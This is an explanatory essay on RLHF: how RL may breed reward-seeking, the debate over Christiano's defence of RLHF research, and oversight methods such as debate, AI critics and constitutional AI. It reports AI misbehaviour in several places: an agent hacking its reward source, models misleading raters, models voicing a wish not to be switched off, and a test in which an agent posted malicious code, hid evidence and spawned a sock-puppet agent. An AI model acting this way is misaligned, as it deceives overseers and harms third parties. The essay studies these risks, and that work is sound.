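Reinforcement learning may produce unintended reward-seeking, so developers need to know when to expect it. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and report testing it on several training set-ups and models.

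The formula for the optimal policy given near the start of this reference shows the basic mechanism. As β falls and the reward counts for more, the average level of any trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward:

change in average trait per unit of 1/β = average(trait × reward) − average(trait) × average(reward)

Training can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards the trait itself, as long as it occurs more often in answers that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy experiment that rewarded only the quality of an action. A separate trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and less common when it tended to accompany low quality. Training could not create the trait if no action showed it to begin with.

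However, a trait's initial rarity does little to stop training from making it common. Suppose each round of training raises a trait's odds by 10%. A trait present in 1% of answers will reach half of them after about 48 rounds. A trait present in 0.01% of answers will take about 97 rounds, only twice as long.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its mathematical toy model, sufficiently varied training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at first. One possible reason is that variety reduces how often each task-specific trick is reinforced. In 10,000 rounds of training on a single task, a trick that works only on that task and the general habit of guessing what the grader wants could both be reinforced 10,000 times. If developers spread the same rounds over 100 tasks, each task's trick gets only 100 rounds,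 but the general habit can still benefit from all 10,000.

If the hypothesis is right, it is a problem for developers, because varied training is also the standard way to stop a model learning narrow tricks. It might also help explain why the replication on Olmo failed, if Olmo's training was shorter or less varied than o3's, but nobody has tested this.

The same mechanism can remove bad behaviour. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using how common a behaviour was beforehand and how much extra reward it earned to predict how it would change during reinforcement learning. A related equation for the reward, fitted on a single run, predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The same approach predicted how far changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. But developers need a grader that can recognise the misbehaviour and score it lower to make such a change.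 They would need help to do that on work that people can't judge, and a model that sought reward might still behave well only where it expected to be graded.

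## The defence of RLHF research as a stepping stone

Paul Christiano defended RLHF research in his essay "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research", published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that people needed a working version of the simple method before they could build and study better ones. The debate over this defence mixes up why the developers worked on RLHF, whether their work did more good than harm, and whether the plan behind it can succeed. These are separate questions, because researchers with good motives can still do harm and useful research can come out of a plan that eventually fails.

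Christiano's early writing supports his account of his motives, so his critics mostly dispute the effects of the work and whether the plan is sound.

### Christiano's argument

The essay starts from views that Christiano says he has held since 2015. Put as a chain of steps, the argument is:

1. The simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to take actions they rate highly.
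2. Simple versions of this will run into difficulties and may prove totally unworkable. Consequences are hard to judge, and a system that turns on its overseers may do damage too quickly for them to correct it.
3. Many of the possible fixes also train a system on expensive judgements of its actions.
4. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that even the simple version was impractical, so its deeper difficulties didn't interest them.
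5. A working version would therefore make it possible to build the fixes and give people a reason to work on them.

Christiano thought it very unclear whether the problems in the second step would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society. RLHF is a stepping stone only if the third step holds. It holds for debate and recursive reward modelling but not for davidad's proposal to train on formal goals in simulation, so someone who expects that proposal to provide the solution has little reason to accept the defence.

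Christiano also argued that most fields make progress by solving real problems one at a time. Before RLHF existed, anyone who wanted to study its subtler failures had to persuade colleagues that they would occur, without a working system to demonstrate them. That case was even harder to make while models still had plenty of ordinary faults. Building the system would also test the arguments about how it would fail, and Christiano thought the safety community was taking some weak arguments too seriously.

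Practical experience was another benefit. Christiano wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky often dismisses plans as too complicated to work, including some only slightly more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. Christiano thinks researchers can build complicated systems in small steps and learn how by doing it.

In the comments, he added that he had wanted to steer people towards a method whose reward they could change. Training a model only to imitate good answers involves no reward to adjust, but a company that uses RLHF can later replace the unaided rater with a better judge and keep much of the same training setup.

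Christiano said that each RLHF research project needs an argument that it helps with important failures, and he asked readers to reject "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'". He was especially keen on training models to give correct answers when overseers can't easily judge the answers and no other feedback is available. He also wanted people to study cases where a model has information it isn't giving its users, and to create small-scale examples of the most dangerous failures.

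Even that kind of work can have downsides. One commenter imagined researchers who train an agent to hack the source of its own reward, to study how this happens. They penalise obvious attempts, then also reward the agent for exploring. It behaves well for a long time while learning about its surroundings, then hacks the reward in a single episode. The researchers now have a useful example of a dangerous failure, but they may also have shown other people that rewarding exploration produces a more capable agent. Christiano replied that weak systems overpowering weak overseers would have a lot in common with stronger systems doing the same. This is a reason to expect the research to be useful, but it doesn't remove the risk of helping others build more capable agents.

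### Cotra's three reasons

Ajeya Cotra gave a similar defence in 2022, when a reader of her essay on AI takeover asked why people concerned about safety worked on RLHF at all. She said that many of them, including Christiano, agreed with her that human feedback alone would probably lead to a takeover. They had worked on it for three reasons:

- **It is better than automated rewards.** The alternative was to train systems to predict text, win games or prove theorems, and hope they became smart enough to generalise to being helpful. Safety researchers wanted to move the culture of AI laboratories away from such easy rewards.
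- **Other methods need it.** Human feedback has to work fairly well before anyone can test debate, recursive reward modelling, or training models to be easier to understand.
- **It is a realistic baseline.** To find out whether a new alignment method helps, researchers have to compare it with something that people would otherwise use.

Only the second reason treats RLHF as a stepping stone. The baseline would be valuable even if the better method had nothing in common with RLHF. The reason about automated rewards is less convincing now, because laboratories have since made program-checked rewards a standard part of training. RLHF may have shifted the culture for a while, but it didn't replace the rewards that worried Cotra.

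Cotra also thought the case for this work was largely historical. She advised safety researchers not to spend much more time refining pure human feedback, for instance by making it work with less data. She said the practitioners she had talked to mostly agreed. Her example of a better direction was OpenAI's work on models that write critiques, which she saw as a step towards debate.

Another participant put a sharper version of this advice to a defender of RLHF, without endorsing it. On this argument, companies would have to make RLHF work anyway to sell their products, so safety researchers could leave it to them and study the problems it wouldn't solve. Whether that would have been better in 2017 depends on how long the companies would have taken to make RLHF work, a question that is also central to the dispute over ChatGPT.

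### ChatGPT and the charge of acceleration

Critics say that RLHF made AI systems more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano answered in the essay that RLHF was not very important to companies' profits at the time. He argued that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that someone else would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable.

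Christiano also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. Without RLHF, people might underestimate AI systems for longer, then catch up abruptly. He preferred earlier and steadier progress because he expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems that were close to dangerous. A commenter objected that it would be better still if people then chose not to rush, and that more capable AI would help reckless developers as well as careful ones.

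Oliver Habryka, who led the team behind the forum LessWrong, disputed the claim about profits. He said RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users, made it far easier to try than earlier models, and released it when most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He expected that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

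Comparing two earlier OpenAI models gives a partial test of whether RLHF made ChatGPT succeed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised training, in which the model imitates examples, including outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons showing that text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement.

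This is some evidence for his view, but commenters pointed out that the two models may have had different training data. And text-davinci-002 had already learned from people's ratings, so the comparison can only show what the reward model and reinforcement learning added, not how ChatGPT would have done without human judgements of its outputs. Someone who uses "RLHF" broadly could say that OpenAI had used it on both models.

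Average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies pay close attention to them when deciding whether to release a product. Habryka saw support for this in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, notorious in February 2023 for its hostility to users. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka considered the result commercially unviable.

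Another commenter thought that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself more than other models trained without RLHF. Habryka was sceptical and offered to bet that more supervised training would still leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT. His argument is plausible, but it relies on a guess about how Microsoft trained one product.

Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. He expected that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good even without the earlier RLHF research, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see a team with no connection to Christiano develop the method. The only other capabilities-focused laboratory he knew of with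 its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

**How much faster did AI progress?** Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, which Christiano called totally unreasonable. Habryka was using a very broad definition of AI investment, which put the 2023 total at between $200 billion and $500 billion. On that definition, $10 billion is a 2% to 5% increase, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree. Another commenter thought the total was inflated and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies, which would make $10 billion a 20% increase.

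They still disagreed about how much the money would speed up AGI. Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2% to 5% might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought this money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI. That alone would raise the estimate to between 3 and 10 weeks. He also feared that ChatGPT had started a race between Microsoft and Google and would attract further investment, which brought his estimate to 8 to 16 weeks.

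| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting 2–5% rise in investment | 1–2 weeks | Three to five times as much, before other effects |
| ChatGPT's total effect on the arrival of AGI | 1–4 weeks sooner | 8–16 weeks sooner |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's success | Small, because imitation would have worked about as well | At least half |
| Would others have developed RLHF? | Yes, when it mattered commercially | Not shown by any independent laboratory |

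All these numbers are rough guesses, and the totals are for ChatGPT's effect, not RLHF's alone. If RLHF was responsible for half of that effect, Habryka's total implies that it brought AGI forward by four to eight weeks. If imitation would have worked almost as well, RLHF's share is close to zero on either man's total. The early researchers are also responsible only for what would not have happened without them. So what companies would have done without RLHF matters more to the dispute than how much people invested in AI.

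Christiano later added a footnote estimating how much he himself had sped up AI. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed it up, but not among the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, or a few days in total.

He thought critics had a better case against safety-minded people for helping to train large language models. But that work was partly connected to RLHF. In a later conversation, a former colleague of Dario Amodei's at OpenAI recalled that the safety team Amodei started there had done the scaling work, partly because its members thought that forecasting AI trends would get them taken seriously. Amodei agreed. One reader took the conversation as confirmation that OpenAI had scaled up its models partly to use RLHF on them. If so, an assessment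 of the downsides of RLHF research should include some of the effects of scaling, which could be much larger than those of the reward model.

### Whether the head start was useful

Another commenter thought that the claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway undermined Christiano's defence, because the research made no difference if the claim is true and is to blame for speeding up AI if it is false. Habryka had noticed a similar tension in people who told him both that RLHF research was commercially unimportant and that their own work on it made a difference.

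Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if others would have done it later, and that most science has its effect this way. If the research did speed up AI, one would still have to weigh that against the benefits. This is a good answer to the dilemma, and it means the benefit depends on what safety researchers could do with RLHF during the extra time.

Christiano said the most compelling argument against the work's value was that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only on later models. By this reasoning, safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked with smaller models. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor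 of about 100.

Suppose that safety researchers got RLHF working in 2019, that companies would otherwise have done so in 2021, and that debate needed models that arrived only in 2022. The two-year head start would then not have led to successful debate experiments any sooner, because RLHF would have been ready by 2022 anyway. If debate had worked on the models of 2019, those experiments could have started two years earlier.

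The head start could still have been useful in other ways. Researchers gained engineering experience, built the infrastructure for collecting judgements, and learned that the later methods needed larger models. But these benefits are smaller than the one claimed in the essay's main argument. The mistake weakens the claim that developing RLHF when Christiano did was worth whatever acceleration it caused, though it doesn't cast doubt on his motives or show that debate will fail on larger models. The 2023 survey made a related complaint about "capabilities capture".

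### Other objections to the research

Some critics worry that RLHF hides problems by training a model to stop doing things that look bad, so developers may feel safe while behaviour that only looks good continues. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately use a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He thought RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. The later experiments on reward-seeking support him, since they used versions of o3 without safety training.

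He also doubted that companies without RLHF would look for deeper fixes. He expected them to try many other quick fixes first, or to use RLHF later. That seems likely, but it addresses only part of the objection. A company's safety researchers can examine a model from before it was trained to behave well, but customers and regulators usually see only the finished product.

One commenter thought a model trained only to predict what people write was safer than one trained with RLHF, because its outputs stay close to things that could really occur, whereas RLHF changes the model in ways that nobody understands well. The commenter also worried that RLHF makes models better at playing characters with goals, which may include not being switched off.

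Christiano replied that nearly all the differences the commenter described also appear when developers train a model to imitate good answers. Another participant pointed out that the best-known example of such odd behaviour came from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained without reinforcement learning. A third said that Anthropic researchers had found that large models trained without RLHF expressed much the same wish not to be switched off.

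Christiano accepted that RLHF gives a model a special incentive to manipulate its raters. But he thought the fair comparison was between equally useful models. To get very capable work out of a text predictor, a user might have to ask it to continue a document written by a future AGI, which he considered far more dangerous than imitating people in a laboratory. He concluded only that RLHF was probably not less safe, and that researchers needed to run experiments to find out.

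One commenter suggested how two models could behave identically but differ in safety. Researchers train the first with reinforcement learning to satisfy a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether it is being truthful. They train the second only to copy the first one's answers. The commenter expected the first model to score as more truthful on the probe because it was trained to do so, which would make the probe a less trustworthy check on that model. This is a real drawback of training against a measurement, but it applies to RLHF only if the reward uses that measurement, and ordinary RLHF rewards only the answer.

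Critics also say that training on judgements cannot lead to aligned superhuman systems, so RLHF is a first step in the wrong direction and lends credibility to a hopeless plan. Christiano agreed that this would be a powerful argument if the premise were true, largely because most of the benefits he claimed would then not be real. But he thought the case for the premise was weak, because almost all of the arguments for it apply only above human level, and it was unclear how far above. He considered it a completely open question whether deceptive alignment would emerge despite simple countermeasures, and thought the existing arguments could not justify 90% confidence that it would, rather than 50%. He also saw room for fundamental improvements to RLHF.

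*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 discussion between Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, one of the proposers of debate as an alignment method. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything much like them, probably could not align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

### What Christiano has said since

In the footnote he added to the essay, Christiano said he still thought RLHF was "great" but that people overestimated its effect on how systems behave, compared with other training methods. By November 2026 he was much more alarmed about AI in general. That month he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. The first, on 9 November, was titled "AI alignment: What's working and what's not" (AI Safety Foundation, *Watch live*, 2026). Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying there that if AI development continues as fast as possible, a takeover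 within three years is "something like a coin flip".

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that "the researchers" at the lectures called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it trains AI systems to get high scores rather than to help people. The article attributes the phrase to Christiano and Hinton jointly, so it is unclear who used it. Christiano had made a similar point in 2023, when he called simple versions of the approach potentially unworkable, so if he did say it, he was not abandoning his earlier defence.

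He also described a recent test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers obstructed it, the agent hid evidence and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request. In 2023, Christiano expected researchers to learn most from systems capable enough to show serious misbehaviour. Researchers now have such systems, but it is unclear whether they have enough time to learn from them.

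A week after the first lecture, Christiano went further, telling Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that laboratories should for now stop improving their pretraining and reinforcement learning methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people shared his view.

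This is compatible with his 2023 argument against slowing AI by holding back RLHF, because his reason in 2026 was security. He said that unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and race ahead. He thought fixing this would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. This concern does not imply that his 2017 work training a simulated robot to do backflips was a mistake.

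His forecasts do affect the defence in another way. In the interview with Patel, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and he doubted that companies could reliably notice when things were starting to go wrong. The plan depends on a period when AI systems are capable enough to show the serious problems but people can still fix them. The shorter that period, the less it helps to have taken the first step early.

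A short period also makes any acceleration more harmful. If superintelligence were a year away, Habryka's 16 weeks would be nearly a third of the time left, while one week would be about 2%. Christiano had suggested in a footnote that bringing forward a ChatGPT-style awakening by a week did only minor harm, because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risks. That is right if safety research grows mainly in response to AI progress, since earlier progress then brings the research forward too. But if the research grows at its own pace, the weeks are lost from the end, when many more people could have used them.

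## Whether the stronger methods arrived

AI feedback guided by written principles, a method that builds on RLHF, has become a standard part of training. Debate, model-written critiques and training models to give checkable answers have helped judges in some experiments, but most of these experiments didn't use the judges' verdicts to train a system. We can test the stepping-stone defence by asking whether each method built on RLHF, whether it beat plain human feedback, and whether developers use it to train leading models.

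### Book summaries, critiques and assisted answers

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a team managed by Jan Leike and Paul Christiano trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people chose between two summaries of the same text, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices, as in ordinary RLHF.

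A rater judging a summary of summaries read only the summaries it was based on, not the novel. Otherwise, each piece of data would have cost over 50 times as much. To test the summaries of whole books, the researchers paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but the model's summaries were on average much worse than those written by people.

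Some mistakes came from splitting up the work. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for someone's hand for a dance, and the model described this as a marriage proposal. A rater who sees only that passage could easily accept the mistake. Errors also built up from one level to the next, which Leike and colleagues had raised as a possible problem in 2018. Training on all levels of the book did no better than training on the first branch.

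OpenAI next trained models to point out flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment behind OpenAI's claim that model-written comments helped people spot 50% more flaws in summaries. The model learned by imitating human critics, without reinforcement learning. In the hardest test, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-notice flaw. Unaided labellers missed it 73% of the time, and those who saw eight comments from the model still missed it 55% of the time.

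To apply the pairwise formula to these figures, suppose raters compare a misleading summary with a sound one and prefer the misleading one whenever they miss its flaw. The misleading summary's reward will then be about 1.0 higher without the critic's help and about 0.2 higher with it. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the misleading summary by about 21,000 in the first case and about 7 in the second. The critic removes most of the misleading summary's reward advantage, but training still favours it because most raters still miss the flaw.

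Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own output. But they also seemed to detect flaws that their critiques left out, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap narrowed as models grew. That is a problem for a method meant to give raters information that the model has and they lack.

Bowman and colleagues measured AI help against a fixed standard, using a design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than most people but worse than experts, then see how close non-experts can get to expert performance with the model's help. The participants chatted with an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF, and answered either difficult exam questions or questions about a long story they had five minutes to consult.

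| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best result) | 66% | 67% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

The assistant closed 55% of the gap between non-experts and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the story questions. Participants learned to cross-examine it, for instance by asking about each possible answer in a separate conversation.

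These results probably overstate how well the method works. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked, but people supervising a superhuman system would not have that advantage. The researchers also left out the best unaided participant in each of the two groups of five, because both already did better than the model. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Even when the participants' combined vote was as confident as the scale allowed, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions.

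### AI feedback under written principles

In December 2022, Anthropic published a method that used far less human judgement. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, without any human labels saying which answers were harmful. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a model trained with ordinary RLHF to be helpful, and give it requests designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
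2. Ask the model to criticise its answer under a principle picked at random from a list of 16, then rewrite the answer. Do this four times.
3. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. Have the new model write two answers to each request, and ask another model which of them better fits one of the principles.
5. Train a reward model on these choices, then use it for reinforcement learning exactly as in RLHF.

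The method replaced human raters only for judging harmlessness. Its final reward model learned from about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons made by AI and about 135,000 helpfulness comparisons made by people. The method also began with a model trained by RLHF and kept RLHF's training process.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. But the comparison was uneven because the instructions had changed. Anthropic's raters had often rewarded evasive refusals when they produced the human labels, whereas the crowdworkers in the new test had instructions to prefer answers that explained their objections. Bai and colleagues thought this change had probably lowered the older models' scores. Labels from human raters with the new instructions might have worked as well as the AI's.

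AI feedback also seemed to lead to the familiar problem of reward overoptimization. With too much training, the model became overly harsh and added stock phrases telling users that they were valued and cared for.

The experiment showed that a model could do a job people could already do, with much less labour and under rules that anyone could read. It didn't show that AI feedback works where human feedback fails, since people can usually tell whether an answer about wifi is harmful. Bai and colleagues wrote that AI supervision might keep up with more powerful systems if the supervisor became more capable along with them and stayed aligned, but they didn't test either condition.

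### Debate with weaker judges

Debate is a more direct attempt to help judges who know less than the system. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two copies of a language model a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. Each copy argued for a different answer over three rounds. The judge never saw the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it.

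They compared this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is a rough stand-in for the worst case of RLHF, in which a system argues for its own answer and raters can't check it independently.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
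| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In an earlier study, people who had the whole story scored 89% on similar questions, so debate brought human judges close to that level.

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping those most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. If this holds more widely, it is a strong argument for debate over plain RLHF, because training for approval would push a system towards the truth if it had an opponent and away from the truth otherwise.

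*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) found only partial support for debate as a method of scalable oversight. The Google DeepMind team tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, and stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though the effect was smaller than in earlier studies.

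The comparison with judges who had no help was less encouraging. Debate helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. When everyone had the same information and the judge was a weaker model, debate gave little or no advantage. This second case is closer to what worries critics of RLHF, because people overseeing a superhuman system may have all the relevant documents and still not follow the reasoning.

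Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend. Judges found a consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so training on their verdicts would not correct its mistakes. In debate, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and only slightly worse at accepting a right one. The researchers warned, however, that consultancy with assigned answers is an easy baseline to beat, since half the consultants must argue for a wrong answer.

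Neither experiment used reinforcement learning to train debaters on the judges' verdicts, which was the original proposal. Under the theory, judges will be accurate only once this training is complete. The training might make debaters better at exposing each other's errors or at exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic, partly because training the judges might also help, since developers usually train language models to answer questions, not to judge debates.

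### A bug-finding critic and solutions people can check

OpenAI trained a much stronger critic two years after its first. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code, and the researchers trained a reward model on those rankings and used it to train the critic. They were using RLHF to build an assistant for the raters, which is the first step in recursive reward modelling.

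The critic caught far more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. People preferred the critic's comments to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT made by itself. OpenAI would have needed a model with roughly 30 times the pretraining to catch as many inserted bugs without this training.

The critic also ran on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked "flawless". In 24% of the cases where it flagged a problem, a second person agreed that the problem was serious. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The two groups of answers were different, since the critic had picked out the suspicious ones, but the purpose was to find hidden faults in real training data.

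Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to better judgments. The critic reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did, although a person working with it reported fewer than the critic alone. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described a separate test in which people had to tell working programs from broken ones without running them. Those with the critic did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance, and Leike called the result "inconclusive".

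McAleese and colleagues didn't train a new coding model on the improved ratings, because comparing the final models would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent mistakes of its own into the ratings, which may make RLHF worse.

Another OpenAI team tried to make the system's answers easier to check instead of helping the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

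They then trained the model against a much smaller one, called the verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model plays two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. A new verifier trains on solutions from both roles, and the next round begins.

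Over several rounds, people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, until these were as easy to check as the original model's. This is surprising because the only judge during training was a small language model. The prover became more accurate, but remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". Leike said the method fell "quite far short" of what the model could do. He suggested letting the model reason freely and then write a separate explanation, which the team hadn't tried.

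The method uses RLHF's pairwise formula and reinforcement learning, but replaces human ratings with known answers. It could help with work that nobody can check only if the habit of clear explanation it teaches carries over from problems with known answers. Training worked with verifiers about a thousandth the size of the prover, measured by computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth.

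### Larger capability gaps and use in practice

If an overseer can be too weak to help, we need to know how quickly oversight fails as the gap in capability grows between the overseer and a possibly misaligned system. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of successful oversight for different gaps in 2025.

This matters most for plans that cross a large gap in small steps, such as recursive reward modelling. Each smaller step should be safer, but having more steps gives oversight more chances to fail. Suppose an overseer has a 50% chance of successfully supervising a much stronger system directly. Splitting the gap into four steps is an improvement only if each step succeeds more than about 84% of the time, and with ten steps the threshold rises to about 93%.

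The recent paper *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes a method with formal guarantees for overseeing AI agents after deployment, and presents it as a complement to debate and other ways of judging stronger models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that many researchers have improved some aspect of a strong model's performance with feedback from small, specialised verifiers. This is evidence that weaker judges can help in training, though on narrow tasks.

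AI feedback is the clearest case of a method reaching production. In his July 2024 talk, after he had left OpenAI, Leike said the ways "we train our models" include using models as reward models and for constitutional AI. Pachocki says OpenAI's graders are now usually AI systems too. The LessWrong post *reflections on the feasibility of scalable oversight* says all the large safety organisations use RLHF-based scalable oversight in some form. That is true if the term includes AI grading, but it doesn't mean they train their models with debate.

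### Krueger's doubts

The AI safety researcher David Krueger doubts that this research is worth much even if it succeeds. In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, he argues that developers should stick to tasks that people feel able to judge without help from AI, and should agree not to build something like an AI chief executive. On this view, research on supervising harder tasks mostly makes AI more capable.

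He later said his main objection is that nobody has yet shown how to build the first safe assistant, a "chicken-and-egg" problem that Casper and colleagues also raised. The proof by induction that Leike and colleagues hoped for in 2018 would therefore have no first case.

This is a serious problem for critics and AI graders, which people have to trust to some extent. It is less serious for debate, which doesn't require either debater to be honest as long as each has an incentive to expose the other. But the experimenters gave the debaters opposing answers and told them to win, so the results don't show that two copies of a capable, deceptive system would keep competing if both could gain by misleading the judge.

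One commenter replied that the danger comes from building smarter models, not from making existing ones more useful. The commenter expected that if companies kept building smarter models but could train them only on feedback from the outside world, the models would become increasingly good at manipulating whatever people could observe. Another commenter thought companies would have strong commercial reasons to work on superhuman supervision as soon as it became practical, so safety researchers should work on something else.

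Krueger conceded that the research could have one good use. Developers could ask two groups of people to examine a system, one with AI help and one without, and release it only if both groups thought it was safe. This would avoid relying on the AI assistant alone, but it would work only for tasks that people can judge without help.

### What the stepping stone led to

| Method | Did it build on RLHF? | Did it beat plain human feedback? | Do developers use it to train leading models? |
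|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising books by parts | Yes | It made feedback much cheaper | Not shown |
| Early critiques (2022) | Only in part, since the critic learned by imitation | People found more flaws | Not shown |
| AI feedback under principles | Yes | Yes on harmlessness, in an uneven comparison | Yes |
| Debate | It used models already trained with RLHF | Mixed | Not shown |
| Bug-finding critic (2024) | Yes | More bugs found, but no clear gain in verdicts | Not shown |
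| Checkable solutions | It reused the machinery, with known answers | Not compared directly | Not shown |

On a favourable reading, RLHF was the stepping stone its developers said it would be. The book summaries, Constitutional AI and the bug-finding critic all extended RLHF directly, and Leike worked on several of these projects. Debate's slow start doesn't count heavily against it, since it needed larger models than Christiano had expected. Researchers also now have results from tests their methods could have failed, which they did not have in 2018.

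On the less favourable reading, the stronger methods were slow to arrive. ChatGPT brought RLHF to a mass market in 2022. The following February, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) told an audience that he had no solutions, only ideas for making progress. In 2024, six years after the debate proposal, Kenton and colleagues still listed training debaters on judges' verdicts as future work. By then, companies had been selling products trained with RLHF for years. Program-checked rewards, which require no human judges, have since become standard too.

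The second reading fits the evidence on deployment better. Commercial incentives may explain much of the difference. AI feedback spread quickly because it replaced expensive human labels, which gave companies a reason to adopt it whether or not it made supervision more reliable. Debate requires extra computing for every judgement, and making solutions checkable reduced their accuracy. Companies have less reason to adopt either method while their customers are happy with the answers they get.

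The technical work still counts in the defence's favour, because a company that decided to pay for stronger methods would have tested designs to start from. But it would have trouble knowing whether those methods had worked. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) asks what people should do when a system trained with such methods appears to misbehave. The system might be responding to something they missed, or the training might have failed, and by assumption they can't judge the work well enough to tell which.
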